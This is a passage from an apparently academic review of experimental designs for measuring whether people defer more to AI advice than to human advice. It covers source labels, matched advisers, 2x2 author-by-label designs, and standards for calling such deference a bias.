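Low compliance causes a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. About 88% of participants in study 1 rejected the score, whether it came from an algorithm or a consultant, even though they had read that it was 95% accurate. They may not have believed that number, or they may have thought that a personnel evaluation captures things about a teacher that no score can. Whatever the reason, the evaluation was so persuasive that the adviser's identity could make little difference. An algorithm might influence people more than a consultant when weaker or more ambiguous evidence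 leaves them undecided.

Some of the 12% who agreed with the score may not have been following it. There were only three teachers, so a participant who clicked without reading had a one-in-three chance of choosing the one with the low score. If 15% of participants clicked without reading, they would account for 5 of the 12 percentage points in each group. They would also shrink any real difference between the groups, because the adviser's identity can't affect people who haven't read it.

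Some attentive participants might also have chosen that teacher without seeing any score, perhaps because they interpreted the evaluation differently. We can't tell how many, because the experiment had no group without scores. If 2% would have made this choice anyway, the consultants' advice changed about 10% of decisions, but if 10% would have, it changed only about 2%. In the second case, comparing the consultants with the algorithm would reveal very little, because human advice that hardly affects anyone doesn't show how people treat advice that does sway them.

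The Dutch experiments would have needed a third group without scores, or a first judgement from each participant before the advice appeared, to measure the advice effect as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an aircraft-identification experiment that took the second approach, recording each person's decisions before and after advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

### A human score against a human evaluation

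The personnel evaluation in study 1 was also a human judgement, so participants in the algorithm group had to choose between a machine and a person, while those in the consultant group had to choose between two sets of people. Because both groups saw the same evaluation, the comparison still shows what happens in this situation when the scores are attributed to a different source. But it may not show how people respond to algorithms in general.

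The contrast between a machine's advice and a person's evaluation could have made participants either more or less likely to follow the algorithm. Some may have thought that deciding about someone's job requires human understanding, and used the evaluation to overrule the algorithm. Others may have suspected the evaluator of favouritism and seen the algorithm as a neutral outsider. Consultants are outsiders too, but they may have seemed less neutral because they have opinions and clients to please. If both reactions occurred, they could have cancelled out and made the two groups look alike.

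Researchers could check this by also varying the source of the contradicting evidence. Half of each group would read that the evaluation came from a personnel officer, and the other half that software had compiled it from classroom records. If people follow an algorithm's score more often when the opposing evidence also comes from software, part of their apparent attitude to the algorithm is a preference for evidence from a human.

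People may follow wrong advice because they ignore the evidence against it or because they never look for that evidence. The school-board participants had little chance to make the second mistake, because they received the contradicting evaluation along with the scores. The students in Skitka's flight task had to check the gauges themselves, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Skitka suspected them of failing to check. The tasks differ in too many ways to compare this figure directly with the 12% in study 1. The human-advice control would work just as well in a task where participants have to open a file or click through to another screen to find the evaluation, and researchers could then record how many people in each group did so.

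## Making human and AI advice equal in everything but the source

In the first Dutch school-board study, the two groups differed only in what they read about who had produced the scores. This is a label-only design, in which everyone gets identical advice and only the source label (the statement of who or what produced the advice) changes.

If researchers assign the labels at random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the label. But that difference may have little to do with whether the adviser is a person or a machine. Someone who reads "human consultants" also learns that there were several advisers and that they give advice for a living, while "machine-learning algorithm" suggests a large amount of data. To claim that participants deferred to a machine because it was a machine, researchers have to match everything else that could make one adviser more persuasive.

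| What to match | What can go wrong | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One adviser gives more detail or better reasons | Show both groups the same recommendations |
| Correctness | One adviser makes more mistakes, or more obvious ones | Plant the same errors in the same cases |
| Format | A percentage looks more precise than a sentence | Use the same layout, length and expression of confidence |
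| Stated accuracy | People follow the adviser with the better record | Give the same figure for both |
| Training and testing | "Trained on thousands of images" sounds like experience | Describe comparable preparation and the same test |
| Expertise | A specialised system competes with a layperson | Choose a human who is qualified for the task |
| Number of people | An average of many guesses usually beats a single guess | Compare the AI with one expert or with a panel, and say which |
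| Order | An early mistake damages trust in everything that follows | Use the same sequence of cases, and if everyone meets both advisers, randomise which comes first |

Giving both groups the same advice equalizes content, correctness and format, but the same mistake can still reduce trust in one adviser more than the other. People might expect software to mistake a scratch on an X-ray for a fracture now and then. A radiologist who did so would seem incompetent, participants might stop listening, and the experiment would exaggerate their deference to the AI. Planting errors that either adviser could plausibly make reduces this risk.

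Descriptions are harder to match, because the same words can mean different things when applied to a person or a program. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) give "learning" and "training" as examples. They also note that "a group of experts" may sound powerful, while "a group of algorithms" is not much more impressive than one algorithm.

### Experiments that change only the label

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave each of 436 American online workers one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, or guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each task had 32 items with two possible answers, and participants moved a slider between the two to show how sure they were. They then saw advice next to a small icon of a person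 or a computer, and could move the slider again. Whichever icon they saw, participants read that the adviser was 80% accurate.

All of this advice came from people. For each item, the researchers averaged the answers of about 50 people who had done the task without advice. Half of the time, they then shifted the average by a fifth of the slider's length, either towards the right answer or away from it. The AI label was therefore false, but participants could not have discovered this because they saw the advice only as a position on a slider.

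The researchers counted participants as acting on the advice if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length.

| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Acted on "human" advice | Acted on "AI" advice | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | +6 points |
| Cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | +6 points |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | +6 points |
| Sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% | −6 points |

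The source effect changed sign with the task, and in each case it favoured the adviser that participants thought was better at that task. Likewise, participants whose belief in their type of adviser was one standard deviation stronger had about 28% higher odds of acting on its advice. These experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who have since used chatbots may no longer think software is bad at sarcasm, so the same experiment could well give different signs today.

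Among people who changed their answer to the other side of the slider, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and human labels in how far people moved. They concluded that the label affects whether people use advice, but not how much they use it once they do. The second conclusion is less secure because it compares only people who responded to the advice. Those who respond to an AI may differ from those who respond to a human, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

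The researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who looked at photographs of skin lesions and decided whether to take a biopsy. This time the advice came from a real image-recognition model, so the human label was false. The dermatologists acted on 29.7% of the advice labelled AI and 29.8% of the advice labelled human, and their accuracy rose by just over six percentage points with either label. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a difference as large as those in the other tasks. As the researchers acknowledge, the human adviser was a stranger, while doctors usually get advice from colleagues they know and trust.

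Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used a crowd as the human adviser. In three experiments with 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw a suggested number, and estimated again. The number came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people". The researchers chose a crowd because the average of a large group's guesses is often accurate, and because people respond more strongly to many advisers than to one.

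In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. People gave it about 0.11 more weight when it came from the algorithm, and the gap grew by another 0.04 on difficult photographs. In the second, each participant received each kind of advice for five photographs. The average gap was 0.07, and on easy photographs it was not significant. In the third, half of the suggestions were twice the true number. People gave these less weight, and the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (over 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). An experiment on automation bias in which the advice is always right could therefore overstate how much more people defer to an algorithm than to other people when the advice is wrong.

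Both labels include the number 5,000, but the 5,000 people all looked at this photograph, while the algorithm practised on 5,000 other photographs. Participants learned nothing about how accurate either adviser was, so they had to guess how much each kind of experience helped. Many may have thought that software can count heads while most people just glance at a crowd. If so, the gap would reflect their judgement of each adviser's competence at this task.

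Another problem in the first experiment was that the adviser apparently began to affect people's first estimates once they had seen some advice. The weight of advice uses those estimates as its starting point. Before anyone had seen any advice, the two groups were about equally confident and took about as long to answer. Over the whole session, however, the people advised by the algorithm were more confident in their first estimates and spent less time on them. Comparing only the first photograph would avoid this problem but would discard most of the data.

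### Which human to compare the AI with

The experiments that gave algorithm appreciation its name mostly compared algorithms with ordinary people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical advice under different labels and found that they relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Hou and Jung collected the descriptions that participants read, which attributed the human advice to "another participant", 48 people in another study, or an average of 275 other participants, depending on the study.

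In one study, Logg and colleagues compared advice from one person, picked at random from 314 earlier participants, with advice from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of all 314. Preferring the algorithm here is sensible because pooling many estimates cancels out some of their errors. A group given the average of the 314 estimates, described as a plain average, would have been a closer match for the algorithm group.

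Hou and Jung noticed that in earlier experiments that found algorithm aversion, the human adviser was often a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person". In those that found algorithm appreciation, the human was usually another participant or simply "other people". One series of experiments on moral decisions mostly found aversion, but found appreciation when participants read that the doctor had a success rate of 75% and the computer system 95%.

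Hou and Jung then produced both results by changing how they described the advisers. Participants answered questions with a number from 0 to 100, such as what percentage of purple was in a mixed colour. Whichever adviser was named, the advice was the participant's own answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9. In the first experiment, the human adviser was another online worker and the machine was an AI system with an impressive name, and participants read that each had scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment. Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second experiment, the human advisers were a group of experts with years of experience, and the algorithm only combined several online workers' answers. Participants gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45.

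A third experiment used three human and three machine advisers. The table shows the average weight participants gave each adviser, and each cell shows the source effect for one human-machine pairing (the machine's weight minus the human's).

| | Group of experts (0.69) | Online worker who beat most others (0.41) | Randomly picked person (0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system that beat most others (0.61) | −0.08 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
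| Randomly picked computer (0.56) | −0.13 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Algorithm combining workers' answers (0.51) | −0.18 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Every machine did worse than the experts and better than the other two human advisers. A researcher who ran only one of these nine comparisons could report algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation, depending on which human they chose. The human advisers differed by up to 0.28 and the machines by up to 0.10, so the choice of human mattered more than the choice of machine.

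The nine individual differences are uncertain. Many participants failed attention checks or seemed to drag the slider at random, and only 129 of the 408 recruits remained in the analysis. Three of the differences were significant when tested separately, but none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experts did have significantly more influence than either of the other humans after the correction. Together with the opposite results of the first two experiments, this is good evidence that the choice of human can reverse the sign of the source effect.

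The AI system and the successful online worker were described with the same record, word for word, but participants gave the AI's advice 0.20 more weight. For the computer and the person who were both "randomly picked," the weights differed by 0.12, which was not significant. Hou and Jung conclude that giving both advisers the same description can't show whom people prefer "by default," because the words "AI" and "computer" already suggest different levels of competence.

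The right human adviser depends on the claim. If a hospital plans to replace a second radiologist with software, the human adviser should be a second radiologist. Online workers can serve as the control if the claim is only that people follow an AI more than they follow their peers. A crowd is a reasonable match for a system that pools many people's judgements, but a poor substitute for a colleague, because people at work don't get advice averaged from 5,000 people. Using a novice makes deference to the AI look large, when it may be sensible to follow a well-tested system more than a trainee.

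Researchers can also include two human advisers of different seniority. Suppose that 30% of doctors follow a wrong diagnosis from a medical student, 45% follow it from an AI system and 55% follow it from a consultant. The source effect would be +15 points if the student were the only control and −10 if the consultant were. With both controls, readers can see that the AI has about as much influence as a fairly senior doctor, and they can compare that influence with the AI's accuracy.

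### What else people infer from a label

Political scientists have studied this problem in surveys about imaginary situations. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a survey information equivalent if switching between them leaves participants' beliefs about the background of the story unchanged. For an experiment on advice, the condition would be:

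background beliefs if told "AI" = background beliefs if told "human", for every participant

In one survey experiment, researchers described a country that was developing nuclear weapons to 3,080 Americans. They told some participants that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and asked whether they would support attacking it. Participants who were told it was a democracy were less willing to attack, but they also thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and more likely to be an American ally. All ten of the background beliefs that the researchers checked differed between the groups. Any of these beliefs could make people less willing to attack, so the difference in support may not be due to democracy itself.

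The words "AI" and "human expert" can lead people to make other assumptions about the advice. People may expect an AI to be more accurate at counting and worse at understanding a patient's circumstances. They may suspect a software company of wanting to sell more software. They may also think that a human adviser, unlike a program, will share the blame if things go wrong.

Whether researchers need information equivalence depends on what they want to know. If a hospital is deciding whether to put an "AI-generated" notice above its software's suggestions, randomly assigning the notice is enough, because the hospital wants to know the notice's whole effect, including what people infer from it. Researchers need information equivalence if they want to conclude that people defer to machines as such, even when they think a machine and a human are equally competent. Whether deferring more because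 of a belief about competence should count as a bias is a separate question.

Suppose that 40% of participants follow wrong advice when it is labelled human and 48% follow it when it is labelled AI. Participants also expect advice to be 70% accurate when it is labelled human and 80% accurate when it is labelled AI. If every 10 extra points of expected accuracy lead another 6% of participants to follow the advice, whatever its source, then the difference in expected accuracy explains 6 of the 8 points, and other effects of the AI label explain the remaining 2.

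The obvious remedy is to state the background facts. Dafoe and colleagues tried this by telling participants about the imaginary country's alliances and trade. Beliefs about alliances and trade then differed less between the groups, though some difference usually remained. Beliefs about unmentioned facts, such as the country's religion and wealth, differed as much as before. Asking participants to think of the situation in general terms didn't help.

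Stating a track record for both advisers also equalises them only partly. Vodrahalli and colleagues told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate, and participants still favoured the AI for paintings and people for sarcasm. They may have disbelieved the figure, or they may have accepted it as an average while expecting the adviser to be better at some items than others, a belief that a single accuracy figure can't correct. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports such uneven trust among investment experts, who believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but had less confidence in its use of tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to put into words.

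Stating a fact to make two conditions equal can even create new differences between them. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if they had set their story in the Middle East, participants' beliefs about religion might have differed more between the democracy and the non-democracy, because religion and democracy are more closely related there than in the world as a whole. Similarly, 80% accuracy might seem impressive for a person and mediocre for a computer, so participants could conclude that the program is badly made or that the person is unusually careful. And if researchers describe a first-year student as 95% accurate at reading brain scans, many participants won't believe it.

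Another remedy is to have chance decide what happens in the scenario. In one version of the nuclear weapons experiment, an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy. Some participants read that the bullet hit the president's head and the army took over, while others read that it hit the president's shoulder and democracy survived. Because the outcome depended on luck, participants had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and most of the differences in background beliefs shrank considerably.

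An advice experiment could tell participants that a clinic tosses a coin to decide whether a doctor or a program reads each scan. They would then have no reason to suspect that the clinic sends easy scans to the program and difficult ones to the doctor. But the coin toss wouldn't change what they think of doctors and programs. Dafoe and colleagues had a similar difficulty with race, because they found it hard to imagine a random process that changes a person's race and nothing else about them.

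Since researchers can't prevent every inference participants make from the labels, they should measure the important ones. After the task, they can ask participants how often they think the adviser is right, whether it has anything to gain, and who would be responsible for a mistake. If the answers differ between the AI group and the human group, the labels were not equivalent. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), most experiments of a related kind, conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a described person or policy at once, don't collect such beliefs, perhaps because researchers worry that asking would affect participants' other answers.

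Asking participants about an adviser after they decide avoids influencing the decision, but the decision can then influence their answers. People who have just followed an AI may call it competent to justify themselves. Hou and Jung asked participants to rate each adviser's expertise after using its advice, and found that these ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in influence. This fits the idea that perceived competence drives the source effect, but the ratings could partly result from following the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked most participants about their beliefs at the end, but they asked a small group both before and after the task and found no systematic change. Similar answers in the human-advice and AI-advice groups are also reassuring, but they don't rule out differences in beliefs that nobody asked about.

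### Crossing the real author with the stated author

A label-only design gives both groups the same text and changes only the stated source, which deliberately removes every real difference between human and AI advice. Outside the laboratory, the two often differ. A chatbot may write long, fluent and confident explanations, while a busy doctor writes two lines. Software may also give the same answer to the same case every time, which people don't always do. If people defer to AI because of how it writes or how consistent it is, a label-only experiment will show no source effect and won't reveal why they defer.

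Comparing real AI advice with real human advice, each honestly labelled, includes these differences but mixes them up with the effect of the label. A 2 × 2 design separates the two by crossing the actual author with the stated author:

| | Participants read that an AI wrote it | Participants read that a human wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it | Honest label | False label |
| A human wrote it | False label | Honest label |

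Comparing cells within a row shows the effect of the label when the advice is identical, and comparing cells within a column shows the effect of the advice when the label is the same. If the label matters more for one author's advice than for the other's, the two factors interact, and neither effect describes the results on its own.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used this design with 50 people in each cell. In each of 300 trials, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw an answer from an AI or from other people and could change their own. The AI was a neural network trained on the judgements of earlier participants. It was only slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from (66% compared with 63%), but much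 more likely to answer "more sad".

The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the other answer disagreed with it.

| | Participants read "AI" | Participants read "another participant" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the AI | 32.7% | 16.8% | 16 points |
| Answers from people | 31.8% | 11.3% | 21 points |
| Effect of who really answered | 1 point | 6 points | |

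Most of the difference comes from the label. People were almost three times as likely to give way to the same human answers when they thought an AI had given them. If the experiment had used only true labels, it would have shown a gap of 21 points (32.7% for AI advice against 11.3% for human advice), with no way to tell how much of it was due to the AI's actual answers. In a separate experiment without an adviser, participants changed only about 4% of their answers when given the chance. So disagreement from a person seems to have had a modest effect, and the AI label added a much larger one.

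The descriptions of the two sources were not well matched, so this result is weaker evidence of deference to machines than it looks. Participants in the AI groups read about "an AI algorithm that was trained to perform the task", which sounds like a trained specialist. The others read about "another participant who already performed the task", which sounds like a peer with no particular skill. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants may have thought the AI was better at the task, in which case learning from it could be rational. To test this, researchers could describe the human as someone who had also trained for the task and had scored as well as the AI.

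The groups may also have differed in other ways. Glickman and Sharot recruited new participants for the two falsely labelled groups after running the honestly labelled ones, so participants weren't randomly assigned to true or false labels. The "other participant" was a mixture of 50 people who contributed six answers each. Fifty people are probably less consistent than one, so the comparison between AI and human answers is partly a comparison between one adviser and many.

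The researchers also measured whether participants' first answers, given before they saw the other answer to each set of faces, drifted towards "more sad" over time. Here the real author mattered more. Compared with their earlier answers without an adviser, participants chose "more sad" 6.4 percentage points more often when the AI's answers were labelled as AI, and 3.9 points more often when those answers were labelled as human. With human answers, the increase was 2.5 points under the AI label and about 1 point under the human label, which was not significant. This is probably because the AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time and the people only about 55%, so participants had a stronger tendency to learn from the AI. An experiment that varied only the label on human answers would have missed most of this drift.

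### Medical advice by author and by label

The label on a medical message and the text itself can have opposite effects on readers. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read replies to a request for a prescription refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the others, which physicians edited minimally. Each reply was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or left unlabeled.

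On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies than for the physicians', whatever the label. It was 0.13 points lower when the label named an AI rather than a human, whoever wrote the reply. Authorship and label did not interact significantly. If their effects add up, patients would prefer an honestly labelled AI reply to an honestly labelled physician's reply by about 0.17 points. A study that varied only the label would therefore have found that patients like AI less, the opposite of what a study with honest labels would have found.

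Patients rated unlabelled replies about as highly as those labelled human, and higher than those labelled AI. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, the AI label lowered satisfaction and the human label did not raise it.

They also conclude that patients "do not experience automation bias", which goes too far because they measured satisfaction with messages, and nobody had to decide whether to follow wrong advice. The AI's replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, so its advantage may not reflect anything specific to AI, since a physician with more time might have written the same thing.

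*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) came closer to measuring deference. In two experiments with 2,280 people in total, everyone read the same answers to questions about topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux, labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. In both experiments, participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if the label mentioned AI, even alongside a physician. In the second, they were also less willing to follow it, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. But the label made no significant difference to whether they saved a link to the service supposedly behind the advice (19.3% for the physician and 18.5% for the AI), so what people think of advice may not predict what they do.

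ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the texts in these experiments, and a physician edited them. Participants who were told that a physician wrote the advice therefore read text in the style of a chatbot. Reis and colleagues could not have found out whether the AI label would matter as much for advice that sounded like a doctor's, because that requires the other half of the 2 × 2 design, in which physicians write the texts.

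False labels only work if participants believe them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medication, three raters who weren't told the source of the answers could reliably tell which ones came from the AI. The raters were also authors of the study and may have known what to look for, but patients who use chatbots every day might notice too. In a 2 × 2 design, the two falsely labelled groups would be the most suspicious. They might dismiss the label or stop trusting the whole experiment, and the result could look like an interaction between author and label.

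Researchers can check for this by asking people to guess the author. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing its source and then guessed who had written it. The researchers could then examine whether the ratings depended on those guesses. In an experiment with false labels, the question would have to come at the end, since asking it earlier would give the deception away.

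Researchers who only want to compare the texts can remove the source label altogether. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, raters saw "Answer A" and "Answer B" in random order and did not know that one came from an AI. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* similarly compares texts by physicians, by an AI and by both together. Participants knew that the types of text differed but not which was which. Such comparisons show whether people prefer the AI's writing, but not how they would treat it if they knew where it came from.

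A 2 × 2 test of automation bias in medicine would also need wrong advice in all four cells. The researchers could choose one wrong diagnosis for each case, have a physician and a language model each write an argument for it, and present each argument under both a physician label and an AI label. All the advice would then be equally wrong, but the physician's and the model's wording would still differ. The researchers could compare how many doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in each cell to see whether the argument or the label had misled them.

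## Deciding when extra deference to AI is a bias

Suppose researchers match a human and an AI adviser perfectly, and participants still follow the AI's wrong advice more often. The participants treat the two advisers differently, but they may be trusting the AI the right amount and the human too little. Calling their behaviour a bias requires a standard for how much deference is appropriate.

Researchers use two standards to decide when deference to AI is automation bias. Under the comparative standard, people show the bias when they defer to an AI more than they would to an equivalent human. Under the accuracy standard, they show it when they defer to an AI more than its reliability warrants, regardless of how much they would defer to a human.

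### The case for each standard

Under the comparative standard, deference to AI is automation bias only if people defer more to a machine than to a comparable human adviser. If they follow anyone who sounds competent, the adviser being a machine doesn't explain their deference. Someone with the same evidence about two advisers has no good reason to treat them differently, so a gap between them is a sign of inconsistency even when nobody knows how much deference either one deserves. This makes the standard useful in cases where the right amount of trust is hard to determine, such as a school board using a score for teachers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used this standard in the Dutch experiments, and *What is Human in Judgment?* uses it in the aircraft-identification experiment. Participants in the latter changed their answers most often when the adviser was an AI, which the study interprets as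 "an overall bias towards automation".

The accuracy standard fits the usual meaning of "bias" in psychology, which is a systematic departure from good judgement. The way people treat human advisers doesn't meet that standard of judgement. Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that suggests people usually give advice too little weight, so someone who gives an AI more than the usual weight may be making a smaller mistake. The accuracy standard is also closer to the 1990s definition of automation bias, which doesn't mention a human adviser.

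The two standards can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the aircraft experiment, members of the public responded in much the same way to AI and human advisers, and to confident and unconfident ones (no difference was statistically significant). Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, changed their answers less often, and they responded to how confident the adviser was but not to whether it was an AI. Neither group shows a clear bias by the comparative standard, but the public did worse by the accuracy standard, at least if confident advisers are right more often.

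### How often a disagreeing adviser is right

For yes-or-no questions, the accuracy standard can be made exact. Let p be the probability that a person answers correctly alone, and q the probability that the adviser is right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. They can disagree in two ways:

- The adviser is right and the person is wrong, with probability q(1 − p).
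- The person is right and the adviser is wrong, with probability p(1 − q).

When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is therefore:

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

The table shows the result for a person who is right 70% of the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Only the adviser is right | Only the person is right | Chance that the adviser is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
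| 90% | 27% of cases | 7% of cases | 0.79 |
| 70% | 21% of cases | 21% of cases | 0.50 |
| 60% | 18% of cases | 28% of cases | 0.39 |

If the person has no other information about who is right, they should switch to the adviser's answer when the adviser is more accurate than they are, and keep their own otherwise. This rule holds whether or not their errors are independent. If the person and the 90%-accurate adviser were both wrong in 8% of cases instead of 3%, only the adviser would be right in 22% of cases and only the person in 2%, so the adviser would be right in 92% of disagreements.

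A person who is right 70% of the time and believes that an AI is right 90% of the time and a colleague 60% should follow the AI in every disagreement and the colleague in none. The source effect would then be as large as possible, even though the person made no error in reasoning. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute the difference between responses to "AI" and "human" advice largely to such prior beliefs. These beliefs may be wrong, but a source effect alone can't show that.

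A person who follows this rule will still accept wrong advice. With the 90% adviser, they give up a right answer in 7% of cases but correct a wrong one in 27%. Many researchers would count the 7% as over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, sets the optimal rate of over-reliance at 0%, though it acknowledges that reaching this rate would require well-calibrated AI and discerning users. People who have no way to tell which advice is wrong can reach 0% only by ignoring all of it.

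In practice, people often accept wrong advice from AI and still rely on it too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person's own judgement in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the correct disagreements and 20% of the wrong ones. That gained them between four and five correct answers per 100 cases, but always switching would have gained eight. These are averages over very different tasks, so they don't mean that everyone should always switch.

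### Four possible results

People can defer equally to a human and an AI and still defer too much to both. Suppose people who are right 70% of the time get advice from a human or an AI, each right 60% of the time, and switch in half of all disagreements with either one. The source effect is zero, but switching corrects a wrong answer in 9% of cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 14%, so accuracy falls from 70% to 65% with either adviser.

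Combining the two standards gives four possible results:

| | Deference to the AI is warranted | Deference to the AI is excessive |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the AI more than an equivalent human | Automation bias by the comparative standard only | Automation bias by both standards |
| People follow both equally | No automation bias by either standard | Automation bias by the accuracy standard only |

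In the top left cell, both advisers might be right 90% of the time, while people switch to the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements and to the human's in 60%. Their main mistake is ignoring a good human expert, and a warning not to trust the AI would make their decisions worse. "Algorithm appreciation" describes this pattern better than "automation bias" because it doesn't imply that people trust the AI too much.

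The term "automation bias" fits the top right cell best. If both advisers are right only 60% of the time, and people switch to the AI in 50% of disagreements and to the human in 30%, they defer too much to both. Of the 50 points for the AI, 30 reflect an error people make with either adviser, and the extra 20 reflect an error they make only with the AI.

In the bottom right cell, as in the example where accuracy falls to 65%, people are too deferential to advice in general. Researchers who use the 1990s definition can still call this automation bias, but they can't conclude that people defer to the AI because it is a machine. In the bottom left cell, people will sometimes follow wrong advice from the AI, but neither standard gives a reason to call that a bias.

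### When researchers mislead participants about accuracy

An AI's actual accuracy can differ from the accuracy users have reason to expect. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, created such a gap to induce anchoring bias. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, and told them the AI helping them was 85% accurate. It was 85% accurate on the 15 practice cases, which the researchers had chosen to match that figure, but only 58.3% accurate on the 36 test cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds, which the researchers took as evidence that extra time reduces anchoring bias.

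In a second experiment, 479 people were also told that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right about 60% of the time. In cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, while people with the AI were right only 36% to 44% of the time, depending on how much time they had and whether they saw the AI's confidence.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling participants' reliance on the AI a bias. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases confirmed it, so participants had good reason to follow its advice. To do as well as the unaided group when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely.

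The formula supports this objection. People working alone in the second experiment were right about 62% of the time. If their errors and the AI's were independent, an AI with 85% accuracy would be right in 78% of disagreements, so following it would be sensible. At its real accuracy of 60%, it would be right in 48%, and following it would make almost no difference on average. Overall accuracy was 61.9% without the AI and between 61.0% and 61.9% with it. Collins also notes that every version of the experiment that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice. Collins suspects that if the AI had been 85% accurate, the problem would have been that people followed it too little.

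But some participants may have deferred too much even if the AI had been as good as the researchers said. A person who is 90% sure of an answer should keep it when an adviser with 85% accuracy disagrees, because the adviser then has only a 39% chance of being right. Rastogi and colleagues chose the reversed predictions so that participants would have enough knowledge to reject them, and many did. To find out whether the others deferred too much, the researchers would have needed to record each person's answer and confidence before showing the AI's prediction.

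Collins's point applies well beyond this study. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best one. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake if it stays dry. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. Some studies that seemed to give enough stated an accuracy for the AI that differed from its accuracy in the cases participants saw. Hullman and colleagues accept that experiments that give too little information can still show that AI advice changed people's decisions, but not that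 the decisions were unreasonable.

One likely reply to Collins is that real users are misinformed too. Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap in their experiment as realistic, because an AI often becomes less accurate when its cases differ from those it was trained on. A hospital may buy software based on tests at another hospital with different patients. An experiment that misleads participants can measure how much harm this does. But the harm comes from a wrong accuracy figure, and the obvious remedy is to test the software locally and tell doctors the result. Doctors who relied on a colleague with exaggerated credentials would make the same kind of mistake.

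The reply is more convincing when users have had a chance to discover the AI's real accuracy. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports simulations in which participants who saw an AI succeed or fail changed their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 85% to 65%, they would lower it to about 75%. Misinformed users would therefore trust a poor AI for too long, which is an error by the accuracy standard, and would also be slow to recognise a good one. Psychologists have long found the same cautious updating in experiments without AI, so it is probably not specific to machines.

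Telling people how accurate an adviser is doesn't guarantee that they will use that information, either. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether 160 people were over 21, and then showed them an AI's answer. They told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Afterwards, those participants estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, while those given no figure estimated 67%. The two groups also responded to the AI's advice in much the same way. So researchers who use the accuracy standard also have a reason to ask participants what they believe about the adviser.

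### Estimating rational updating in radiology

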